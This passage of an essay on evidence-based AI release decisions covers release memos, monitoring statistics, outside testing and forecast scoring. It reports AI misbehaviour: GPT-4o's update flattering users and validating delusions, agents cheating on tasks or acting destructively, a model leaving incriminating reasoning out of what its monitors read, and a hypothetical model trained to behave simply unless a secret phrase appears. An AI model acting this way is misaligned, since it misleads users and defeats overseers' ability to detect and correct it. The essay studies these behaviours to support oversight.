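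In their main argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with a model, for example by forbidding a release. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and monitor effects after release. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it's a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. In February 2025 they found that, of seven jurisdictions they compared, only the European Union required developers to report on their models' effects after release.

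Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that paperwork is a burden, but it is usually a much lighter one than a ban, and leading developers had already promised to do much of it. The second is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that policymakers would then have been persuaded by evidence, which is what advocates of evidence-based policy want.

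This argument is convincing for process rules, and there is less disagreement about them than the slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for registration, incident reporting and monitoring, although they did not specify a role for regulators. But the argument does not settle what to do with a particular model on release day. Blocking a capability or withholding a model is a substantive restriction, even when a company imposes it on itself. The harder a restriction is for the developer to lift, the more evidence it should require. A filter due for review in eight weeks can rest on a plausible concern, while an indefinite ban needs a much stronger case.

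### The release memo

A developer can make such a review possible by writing a short memo before release that lists the claims that remain open, when each answer is expected, and which results would reverse the decision. OpenAI's August 2019 post and Anthropic's April 2026 condition both included some of this information, but neither was specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the condition had been met. The next table shows what the invented chatbot company from the first section might have written in April. The thresholds are also invented.

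| Open claim | Evidence at release | Answer expected | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely encourages self-harm | 10,000 clean scripts, which cannot rule out rates below 3 in 10,000 | Mid-May, from a sample of real conversations | A rate above 1 in 10,000: the company sends people in crisis to the older model |
| People in crisis who use it come to no more harm than similar people who do not | None that bears directly on the outcome | Next spring, after the model's replacement in October | Higher harm among users: the company restricts the successor |
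| Its safeguards would stop someone seeking help with a weapon | 200 hours of attempts by hired attackers | No date | A bypass that yields usable instructions: the company blocks the whole subject until it has a fix |
| Conversations need a two-hour limit | A plausible worry about long conversations | End of June | Harmful replies no more common in the second hour than in the first: the company raises the limit |

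The second row shows the people who approve the release that this model will never undergo its most important test. They might still approve it, but they should not do so believing that the spring study will protect its users. The fourth row includes a condition for loosening a safeguard. Developers tend to leave out such conditions, as Anthropic did when it adopted ASL-3 early.

The memo should also record the probability of serious harm assumed in the decision, the break-even probability, and the name of someone with the authority to reverse the release. It should also tell that person what to do if a study isn't completed or its date passes without a result, such as keeping the safeguard for eight more weeks or withdrawing the feature. Otherwise, a provisional decision can become permanent because no result arrives to prompt a review.

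## Monitoring a model after release

In its memo, the fictional company promised to report by mid-May how often its chatbot encourages self-harm, and by the following spring whether people in crisis came to more harm. It will miss both dates unless it starts collecting the right evidence on release day. The company can answer the first question by sampling conversations, but not the second, because its logs don't record what happens to users after they close the chat.

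A developer can learn about a model in use from four main sources.

| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered reports: complaints, ratings, public posts | Failures that nobody thought to test for | How common a failure is; harms that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Sampled traffic: a random sample of real conversations, sorted by a grader | The rate of any misbehaviour visible in the model's replies | What happened to the user afterwards; conversations outside the sample |
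| Outside tests: independent testers give the live model set tasks or attack it | How models compare; whether a developer's own figures are plausible | How often real users meet the situations in the test |
| Follow-up studies: researchers question the same users over months | Slow changes in people's lives | Very rare harms; effects that appear after the study ends |

Developers have few agreed methods for any of this. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on the subject and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, describes the obstacles that came up. Workshop participants often did not know what to measure, and real outcomes to compare a model's answers with tend to arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The report does not recommend methods. Because it draws on people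 who already work on monitoring, it is a better guide to which obstacles exist than to how common each one is.

### Incidents without a denominator

The easiest evidence to collect is a list of incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 incidents of AI agents misbehaving, taken from public posts such as bug reports and forum threads. A language model sorted them into categories. In 622 of them, an agent did something destructive. Of all 3,607, the site rates 121 (3.4%) as severe and 1,468 (40.7%) as negligible. It describes the incidents as unverified user reports.

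A list like this is useful for finding out what can go wrong. To work out how often it goes wrong, a reader also needs the *denominator*, the number of occasions on which it could have. Suppose users report 300 incidents in 3 billion conversations with one model, and 100 incidents in 200 million conversations with another. The second model has fewer reported incidents but five times the rate, at 5 per 10 million conversations compared with 1 per 10 million for the first.

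Dividing complaints by use doesn't correct for changes in people's willingness to report. If one affected user in 1,000 normally complains and a newspaper story raises that to one in 200, complaints will rise fivefold while the harm stays the same. Participants in the NIST workshops said that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage, and that pop-up surveys mostly get answers from unhappy users. The share of reports that are severe is also unreliable, since people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a needless question.

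User reports are most useful for deciding what to measure, and drug regulators use reports of side effects the same way. Once a few users complain about a new kind of failure, the developer can write a grader for it and count how often it occurs in a random sample of traffic.

### How many conversations to sample

A random sample of replies lets a developer estimate how often a harm occurs, but the sample has to be large if the harm is rare. Suppose a developer knows that its model normally gives unsafe help with self-harm in 4 of every 100,000 replies, close to the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. The developer wants to notice if this doubles to 8.

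In 250,000 conversations, the developer should see about 10 harmful replies at the old rate and 20 at the new one. The actual count will vary by chance. When the expected count is *μ*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is given by the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = *e*^−*μ* × *μ*^*k* / *k*!

Adding up these probabilities gives a 4.9% chance of a count of 16 or more if the rate is still 4, and an 84% chance if it has doubled. The developer can therefore set the alarm at 16. With only 100,000 conversations, an alarm with a false positive rate below 5% would miss the doubling more than half the time.

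In its study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI graded about 50,000 conversations for each day covered. At that rate, the developer would collect the 250,000 conversations it needs in five days. At 10,000 a day it would take 25 days, and at 1,000 a day it would take 250, which is longer than OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to outside developers. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 4 to 5, with similar reliability would require about 3 million conversations, or two months at 50,000 a day.

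These figures assume that the developer knows the old rate exactly. OpenAI's rate for GPT-5.2 in the same category was about 5 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000, so it is based on roughly ten replies. The true rate could be from 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000, and the apparent improvement with GPT-5.4 may be due to chance. If a developer has to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, each sample needs to be about twice as large.

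Grader mistakes also matter more when the harm is rare. A grader that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000 would still produce about ten false flags per 100,000, which is more than the number of harmful replies. The developer would then need nearly three times as many conversations to see the doubling. It can avoid this with little work by having people read the flagged replies, since a sample of 250,000 would contain only about 35. Harmful replies that the grader misses are harder to deal with. If it misses half of them, the developer needs twice the sample, and reading the flagged replies will not reveal the missed ones.

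### Looking every day

The 4.9% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, but a monitoring team tests repeatedly. If it checks a fresh batch of 250,000 conversations every five days, it will run 73 tests a year. Even if nothing changes, it should expect three or four false alarms and has a 97% chance of at least one. A team tracking 20 behaviours, the number in OpenAI's study, would get about 70 false alarms a year and might well start ignoring them. Rechecking a running total every day also adds false alarms, though fewer, because each total overlaps with the one before.

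A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks. The team keeps a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be at the new rate to how probable they would be at the old one. The ratio starts at 1. A harmful reply is twice as likely at 8 per 100,000 as at 4, so each one doubles the ratio. A harmless reply is very slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the ratio by 0.99996. After *n* conversations with *k* harmful replies, the ratio is about

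*R* = 2^*k* × *e*^(−0.00004*n*).

The team raises the alarm if *R* ever reaches 20. If the rate has not changed, *R* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever having $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The team can therefore check after every conversation and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the rate is 8 from the start, the alarm comes after about 210,000 conversations on average, slightly sooner than with the single test.

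The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of test in the 1940s. In monitoring, a long quiet period drives the ratio down, so the test is slower to detect a later increase in harm. After a million conversations at the old rate, *R* would typically be about 1 in 200,000. If the rate then doubled, the team would need roughly 800,000 conversations to bring *R* back to 1. Factories use a variant called *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", which resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With CUSUM, the team gives up the lifetime guarantee and accepts occasional false alarms. At 50,000 conversations a day, an alarm threshold of about 180 would give roughly one false alarm a year for each behaviour and catch a doubling in about six days.

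Both tests assume that only the new model or chance can change the count. In practice, the count can also change because students go on holiday, a news story changes what people ask about, or developers adjust the running system. An alarm can therefore reflect a real rise in the rate that the new model didn't cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The fault became apparent within days, even though OpenAI had no measure of it.

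The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

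The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. If the model had learned to win approval by agreeing with people, it would score well in both training and the test. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the approval was deserved.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In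 this case *T*, the time until a fault is corrected in the earlier calculation, was less than a week.

Volunteered reports worked well here because the fault was common and users could recognise it from a single reply. OpenAI could act quickly because it had the previous version ready. But it did not publish how often either version was sycophantic, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the update was, or how sycophantic the restored version still is.

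OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. This last promise is probably the most valuable, because the next unexpected fault may also have no test. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since OpenAI did not say how strong the testers' objections would have to be.

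### Harms that users don't report

The same system could easily have missed emotional dependence. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may like it, use it more and give it good ratings, all of which look like success in an A/B test. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But satisfaction can also be misleading, because people may be satisfied with a chatbot that is making them lonelier.

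Developers can use large samples of logs to find possible problems that need closer study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations showed a severe potential for these harms, but users gave higher ratings to conversations where the potential was greater. The researchers could judge only the potential for harm, not what users went on to believe or do.

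Researchers have to follow people over time to measure how a chatbot affects them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people.

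The trial does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare use with no use.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,532 people, in which the researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. A month of regular use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Because the researchers controlled the model's manner,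 this is better evidence that manner can foster attachment. The trials do not show what happens after a year, or how strong the effect is with any product on sale.

A developer could study dependence on its own model by enrolling volunteers at release and questioning them again after one, three and six months. It could randomly assign half of them to a version that encourages breaks and contact with other people. Suppose 7% of those using the ordinary version became dependent within six months, compared with 5% of the others. The study would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 3,200 if 30% drop out. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that even studies exempt from full ethics review can wait months for approval, so the developer should apply well before release. It should also record which version of the model each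 person used, because it will probably update the model during the study.

### Tests by outsiders

Developers hold most of the data described so far and decide what to publish, but independent testers can examine any model that the public can use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, has results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

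One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A company choosing an agent can use this comparison because all the models faced the same tasks. But the rates on the company's own work may differ, depending on how closely that work resembles the 25 scenarios.

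Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. The success rate of 2.8% per attempt is much more informative than the number of successes, but attackers' results varied widely. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. The overall rate therefore underestimates the danger from a skilled attacker.

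Outside tests also go out of date when a developer changes a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Tests run on GPT-4o in March 2025 did not cover the sycophantic version introduced in late April. Testers therefore need to date their results and repeat at least a few tests on the live model between releases.

### Privacy, other companies' products and downloaded copies

Even the developer sees only some of what people do with its model. OpenAI's sample left out temporary chats. People may choose these to discuss something sensitive, so the rate of harm in them could be quite different.

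Reading more conversations would fill this gap but reduce users' privacy, and removing names protects them only partly. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of what an AI agent did could identify its user. Summaries of broad patterns are safer but omit details that an investigator may need. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could grade a random sample of conversations on its own systems, publish the counts, and let an auditor rerun the grader there without taking the conversations off those systems.

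When another company builds a product on the model, no one has all the information. Stein and Dunlop describe the information as split among the companies that host models, those that build applications, the users and the people affected. If a recruitment firm uses a model to screen applicants, for example, the developer may see the requests and the firm knows whom it rejected, but a rejected applicant may not know that AI was involved. Developers often promise business customers privacy, which can also prevent the developers from sharing logs. A developer could partly address this by requiring customers, in the sales contract, to report how many times they used the model, how many complaints they received and how many they confirmed.

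One workshop participant pointed out that downloadable models are harder to monitor because the developer receives no logs from other people's copies. Outsiders can test these models thoroughly, including modified versions, and companies that host copies can monitor their own customers. But no one can count total uses, so no one can calculate an overall rate of harm. A developer that plans to publish weights should say in its release memo that it will never have this rate.

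### Keeping old models, graders and logs

Suppose harmful replies double in June, a month after a developer updates its model. The new model may be worse, or users may have started asking riskier questions. If the developer has kept the old model, it can run both models on the same sample of June conversations. If both give harmful replies equally often, the change in users' questions is the likely cause. If the new model gives them more often than the old one, the update is probably the cause.

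For this comparison, the developer has to keep the old model's weights, system prompt and filters, as well as the software that connected the model to its tools. Otherwise, differences in the software could distort the comparison, as they distorted OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

The grader can change too, and a developer that replaces it in the same week as the model it grades cannot tell which change affected the result. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on an older set of tests because the graders had changed since OpenAI first published them. A developer can keep its results comparable over time by running the old and new graders on the same few thousand replies, including many known failures, before it switches.

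Researchers can use old logs to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the logs were made. Researchers at NIST searched transcripts from past tests of AI agents for cases of cheating, such as finding a solution that the agent was not supposed to have. People checked every reported case, though the search may have missed others. The agency had collected the transcripts for different purposes, so the number of samples and the choice of models varied between tests, which makes the models hard to compare.

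Keeping every conversation indefinitely would put users at serious risk, but routinely deleting conversations can make it impossible to answer safety questions later. If the invented chatbot company deletes all chats after 30 days, nobody can match them to hospital records the following spring. Removing users' identities from the chats would protect users better, but it would also prevent the match. The company could keep two separate collections. One would be a random sample without identities, for testing new graders. The other would hold the full records of volunteers who agree at release to take part in the hospital study, and the company would delete these records once the study is finished.

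## Judging the prediction when the result comes in

By mid-May the invented chatbot company has the sample of real conversations it promised in its release memo. If the chatbot encourages self-harm in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the company has to send people in crisis to the older model. Suppose the grader, and the people who check its flags, find 22 harmful replies in 250,000 conversations. The limit for a sample of that size is 25, so the company appears to have passed.

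A count of 22 doesn't settle whether the true rate is below the limit of 10 per 100,000, because any rate from 5.5 to 13.3 is plausible at the usual 95% standard. The memo should have specified whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the top of that range. The count itself could also be disputed. If the readers were unsure about five more replies, including them would raise the total to 27 and trigger the change. An employee who knows the running total also knows how each ruling will affect the company, which could bias their decisions.

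An independent judge avoids most of these problems. The judge draws the sample, runs the grader that the company registered, and has two people who don't know the running total rule on doubtful replies. The judge applies the registered scoring rule only after these steps. The judge also records every departure from the plan, the reason for it, and whether anyone had already seen the outcomes. The contract should require the judge to publish on a fixed date whatever the result, since a company with a veto will be tempted to use it on its worst results.

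A prediction also needs a rule for deciding whether a behaviour is new. Without one, a company that forecast no new kinds of misbehaviour could protect its forecast by classifying each new kind as a known one. Williams and colleagues registered criteria for this decision, and planned to have each candidate behaviour judged independently before counting how often it occurred.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

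If the judge had found 60 harmful replies, many people would conclude that the company was wrong to release the chatbot, even if its evidence in April justified the release. Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker could have known.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases. In one, a man of 55 has chest pain that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

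Each student rated both versions, and many repeated an answer they remembered, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and showed each person only one version. The bias was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who thought that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

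The same bias affects how people judge cautious decisions. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that he would have lost the gamble, and 9.3 if they learned that he would have won. A developer that delays a model can likewise expect harsher judgment if the model turns out to be harmless.

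Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is still fair evidence against a decision when outsiders do not know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive them. Many AI releases fit that description. A release memo helps because it records what the company knew at the time. A review panel can use the memo to grade the decision in the week of release, before any outcome can bias the panel. The later result then counts towards a separate grade for the forecast.

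### Warnings that prevent the harm

A correct warning can look false because somebody acted on it. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) cites the 1970 British election as an example of a self-destructive forecast. Polls pointed to a landslide for Harold Wilson's Labour government, but it lost. The forecaster thinks some Labour supporters didn't bother to vote because of the polls.

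*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that in some cases no single forecast can be right. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few cases, and a low forecast leads to many. The solution is to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts can be correct whatever the officials do.

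An AI developer could likewise forecast 40 harmful replies per 100,000 without a new filter and 8 with it. If it installs the filter and measures 8, the forecast of 40 remains untested. The developer can test it by recording each draft reply before the filter acts and counting all the harmful drafts, including those the filter keeps from users. It could also switch off the filter in a random 1% of conversations for comparison. That might be acceptable if the filter blocks rude replies, but not if it blocks instructions for making poisons.

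Safeguards can change a lot between models. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. OpenAI also lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model, so someone judging the prediction only by harm on the new model would miss any harm that moved to the less capable one.

When a developer makes paired forecasts, the judge can normally score only the one whose condition came true, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can then fail to reward honest forecasts. In a hypothetical case, a regulator requires a filter whenever the developer puts the chance of a serious incident without it above 20%. The true chance is 15% without the filter and 1% with it. If the developer reports both honestly, it releases the model without a filter and expects a Brier penalty of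 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. If it claims 25% instead of 15%, the regulator requires the filter, the judge scores only the 1% forecast, and the expected penalty falls to 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Exaggerating the risk improves the developer's expected score, and nobody can show that it exaggerated because the model is never released without the filter.

For a forecast *p* and a true probability *q*, the expected Brier penalty is

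(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second depends only on how unpredictable the event is. Exaggerating lowered the expected penalty in the example because it made the outcome more predictable. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the error alone. The honest developer and the exaggerating one would then both expect a penalty of zero, so exaggerating would bring no advantage, though it would still go undetected. Estimating the error generally requires repeated outcomes, which a developer has for replies in a log but not for incidents that happen once in a decade.

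### What one rare event shows

Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious incident in the next year at 1%, and a critic puts it at 5%. If the incident happens, the critic will have given it five times the probability that the developer did. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now be 83% confident in the critic's. But someone who had thought the developer's figure ten times as likely to be right should still think it twice as likely.

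A year without an incident is far weaker evidence. It is only 0.99 ÷ 0.95 = 1.04 times as probable under the developer's forecast as under the other forecast, so a reader who gave the two equal odds would move to just 51% for the developer's. It would take 73 such years to favour the developer's figure by 20 to 1. For the same reason, a 2028 without a catastrophic outbreak will hardly test the biology forecasters' 0.3% estimate.

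Judges can learn more by pooling forecasts. If a developer gives each of 100 unrelated incidents a 1% chance, about one should happen. The chance of five or more happening is below 1% if the forecasts are right, and better than even if each incident's true chance is 5%. The incidents have to be unrelated because 100 forecasts that all depend on the same filter could fail together, and would then provide little more evidence than one.

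### When conditions change

During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists had to judge forecasts while conditions changed quickly. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections, each with four scenarios covering matters such as vaccine uptake and new variants. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* that unexpected variants overturned the assumptions in seven rounds, after 22 weeks on average.

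Howerton and colleagues scored only the scenarios and weeks that had stayed close to reality, 31% of the total. Even there, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time contained it only about 79% of the time. Changing conditions therefore did not explain all of the error, and the models' ranges were also too narrow.

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, divide the gap between a projection and an outcome into the model's error under the conditions it assumed and the effect of conditions turning out differently. These can cancel out. Suppose a developer forecasts 30 harmful replies per 100,000 with its current filter, then installs a better filter and measures 30. If the rate with the old filter would have been 60, the forecast was half what it should have been, and it matched the measured rate only because the new filter halved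 the number of harmful replies.

Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to estimate the forecasting model's own error. First, the judge can score only forecasts whose assumptions nearly held, as the Covid hub did, but this leaves many forecasts unscored. Second, the judge can rerun the forecasting method with the conditions that actually occurred, measure the errors across many places, and use them to estimate the errors under the assumed conditions. Forecasters may be tempted to use what they have learned since, so they should hand over working code at registration. Third, the judge can estimate what would have happened under the assumed conditions by using data from places where conditions differed, such as countries that received a new filter in different months. Howerton and Lessler prefer the third method when the data allow a good statistical model, and suggest comparing its results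 with those from rerunning the forecasts.

A fixed measuring method can become less sensitive when the model changes. This is one possible reason GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor in the simulated coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI found this evasion mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, so the drop in flags may well reflect better behaviour. A judge could check by planting known cases of misbehaviour from both models in the material a monitor reads. If the monitor caught 80% of the planted cases from the old model and 40% from the new one, half as many flags would mean that the new model misbehaved about as often as the old one.

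Some forecasts are never resolved because the company stops measuring. Suppose a company registers 20 forecasts of whether a harm will stay below a limit, publishes results for 12, and was right about 11 of those. Its apparent accuracy is 92%, but its accuracy on all 20 could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. The judge should publish that range and count a missing result as a failure unless the registration named a reason for cancelling the forecast, such as withdrawal of the model. Without this rule, a company that expects a bad result can protect its apparent accuracy by not measuring.

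### Turning past errors into a safety margin

A developer can use the errors in its past forecasts to set a safety margin for the next one. For each past forecast, it divides the measured rate by the forecast rate, so a ratio of 2 means the harm was twice as common as expected. It then multiplies its next forecast by one of the highest ratios. The result has to be below the highest rate the developer accepts.

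OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 can serve as an example. If the next forecast is like the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 gaps below, between and above the 20 sorted ratios, so the chance that it is no higher than the *k*th smallest is *k*/21. The last column assumes a limit of 50 harmful replies per 100,000.

| Ratio used as the margin | Chance that the next outcome stays within it | Highest acceptable forecast |
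|---|---|---|
| 18th of 20: 3.0 | 86% | 16.5 |
| 19th of 20: 3.5 | 90% | 14.1 |
| 20th of 20: 20.7 | 95% | 2.4 |

The calculator-hacking forecast alone accounts for the jump from 3.5 to 20.7. OpenAI says it has since corrected the suspected cause, which is a reason to expect smaller errors, but it should keep the old ratio in the list until new results show that the correction worked. If a developer is allowed to delete its worst error after explaining it, its margin will always be small. Coverage of 99% would require at least 99 past forecasts.

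An earlier record of forecasts would have given OpenAI a fairly good margin of error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues give after-the-fact forecasts for nine kinds of disallowed content in each of two previous releases. The largest of the 18 error ratios is 4.0, for help with violent crime. A margin of that size would have covered 19 of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. The exception, calculator hacking, exceeded it fivefold, so a margin that usually holds does not limit how large the remaining errors can be.

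The 20 ratios are also weaker evidence than 20 independent ratios would be, because they all come from the same model, the same two weeks and the same software. A fault in the software could push many of them in the same direction. Results from several releases would be stronger evidence than results for another 20 behaviours from the same release.

### Testing whether developers understand their models

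Developers add to such a record only when they release a model. The prediction tests that Chan proposed in 2024 would let a regulator check a developer's foresight on many questions before release. They would work as follows:

1. The developer submits a model with its own test results, and the regulator writes a more varied set of tests of the same kind. If the developer had tested for help with some chemical weapons, the regulator might choose others.
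2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run the new tests.
3. The regulator describes each test in detail.
4. For each test, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed.
5. The developer answers yes or no.
6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model does.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release, depending on how much harm the model could do.

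With 50 questions, a person tossing a coin has about a 3% chance of getting 32 or more right, so a score of 32 would probably not be luck. But beating chance is not enough, because if the model passes 45 of the 50 tests, answering yes every time is 90% accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation. For 27 newly released models, they used five known scores to predict the others with a median error of 4.83 points. A developer could use the same arithmetic without understanding its model, so its predictions should have to beat those of a statistical formula as well as those of Chan's control group. Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied mainly abilities such as mathematics and coding, and misbehaviour may be harder to predict from other scores.

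Chan acknowledges that a developer that doubts its tests could run more of them without predicting anything, and that if all developers predict about equally badly, testing each one adds little. Chan also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much a developer should be allowed to know, or how accurate even a well-informed developer could be. Chan suggests that developers begin with low-stakes trials on their own models.

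A 2023 blog post, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, proposed a much stricter test that would require developers to predict the probability a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. Its author withdrew the proposal in 2024. A commenter pointed out that a developer would pass the test if it correctly predicted that its model would cause harm, and Chan's version has the same gap. Prediction tests measure understanding, so a regulator would still need a separate limit on harm.

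### How developers could game the record

The easiest way for a developer to make its forecasts look accurate is to predict many things that hardly ever change. Those forecasts will not beat the assumption of no change, so the main result should be how the forecasts compare with that assumption. Someone other than the developer should also choose some of the questions.

A developer can also inflate its risk estimates. If it forecasts 100 harmful replies per 100,000 and measures 20, it can announce that the model is five times safer than expected. A proper scoring rule penalises this, and the ratio of measured to forecast harm, 0.2, stays on record. A developer that wants to release also has a reason not to inflate, because a higher forecast is more likely to exceed a fixed limit. The margin should never be less than 1, because otherwise a developer could inflate its forecasts for several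 harmless models to get a margin of 0.2, then use it to get a dangerous model approved.

Selective publication is harder to detect from outside. If a developer files every forecast with an independent registry on the day it makes the forecast, readers can at least count the ones that never received a result. Outside reviewers can also compare a company's reports over time, which could reveal that the company had stopped publishing a particular rate. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review that compared Anthropic's system card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed the reporting and did not test the models.

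A developer might change the model to suit the test. One commenter on the 2023 post suggested that a developer could train a model to behave very simply unless a secret phrase appears in the prompt. The developer could then predict every answer in the regulator's test and use the phrase after release. The commenter compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. A judge can guard against this by also scoring forecasts against real use of the released model.

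All of these tricks become more tempting as the penalty for a wrong forecast rises. A developer that expects to be fined for an error may make only vague forecasts or none, and if forecasting is voluntary, the penalties fall on the companies that were open enough to try it. Some penalties would also fall on developers that were just unlucky, since an event correctly given a 1% chance still happens about once in a hundred times. But a developer that loses nothing by being wrong has little reason to improve its forecasts.

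A workable compromise is to penalise developers for failing to register a forecast, measure the outcome or publish the result, and to respond to honest forecasting errors only by increasing the safety margin. A larger margin can still delay the next release, but it is proportional to the errors, and the developer can reduce it by forecasting better. Legal penalties would apply only to concealment and to ignoring a result that the developer had promised to act on.

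## How drug regulators act on evidence that comes after approval

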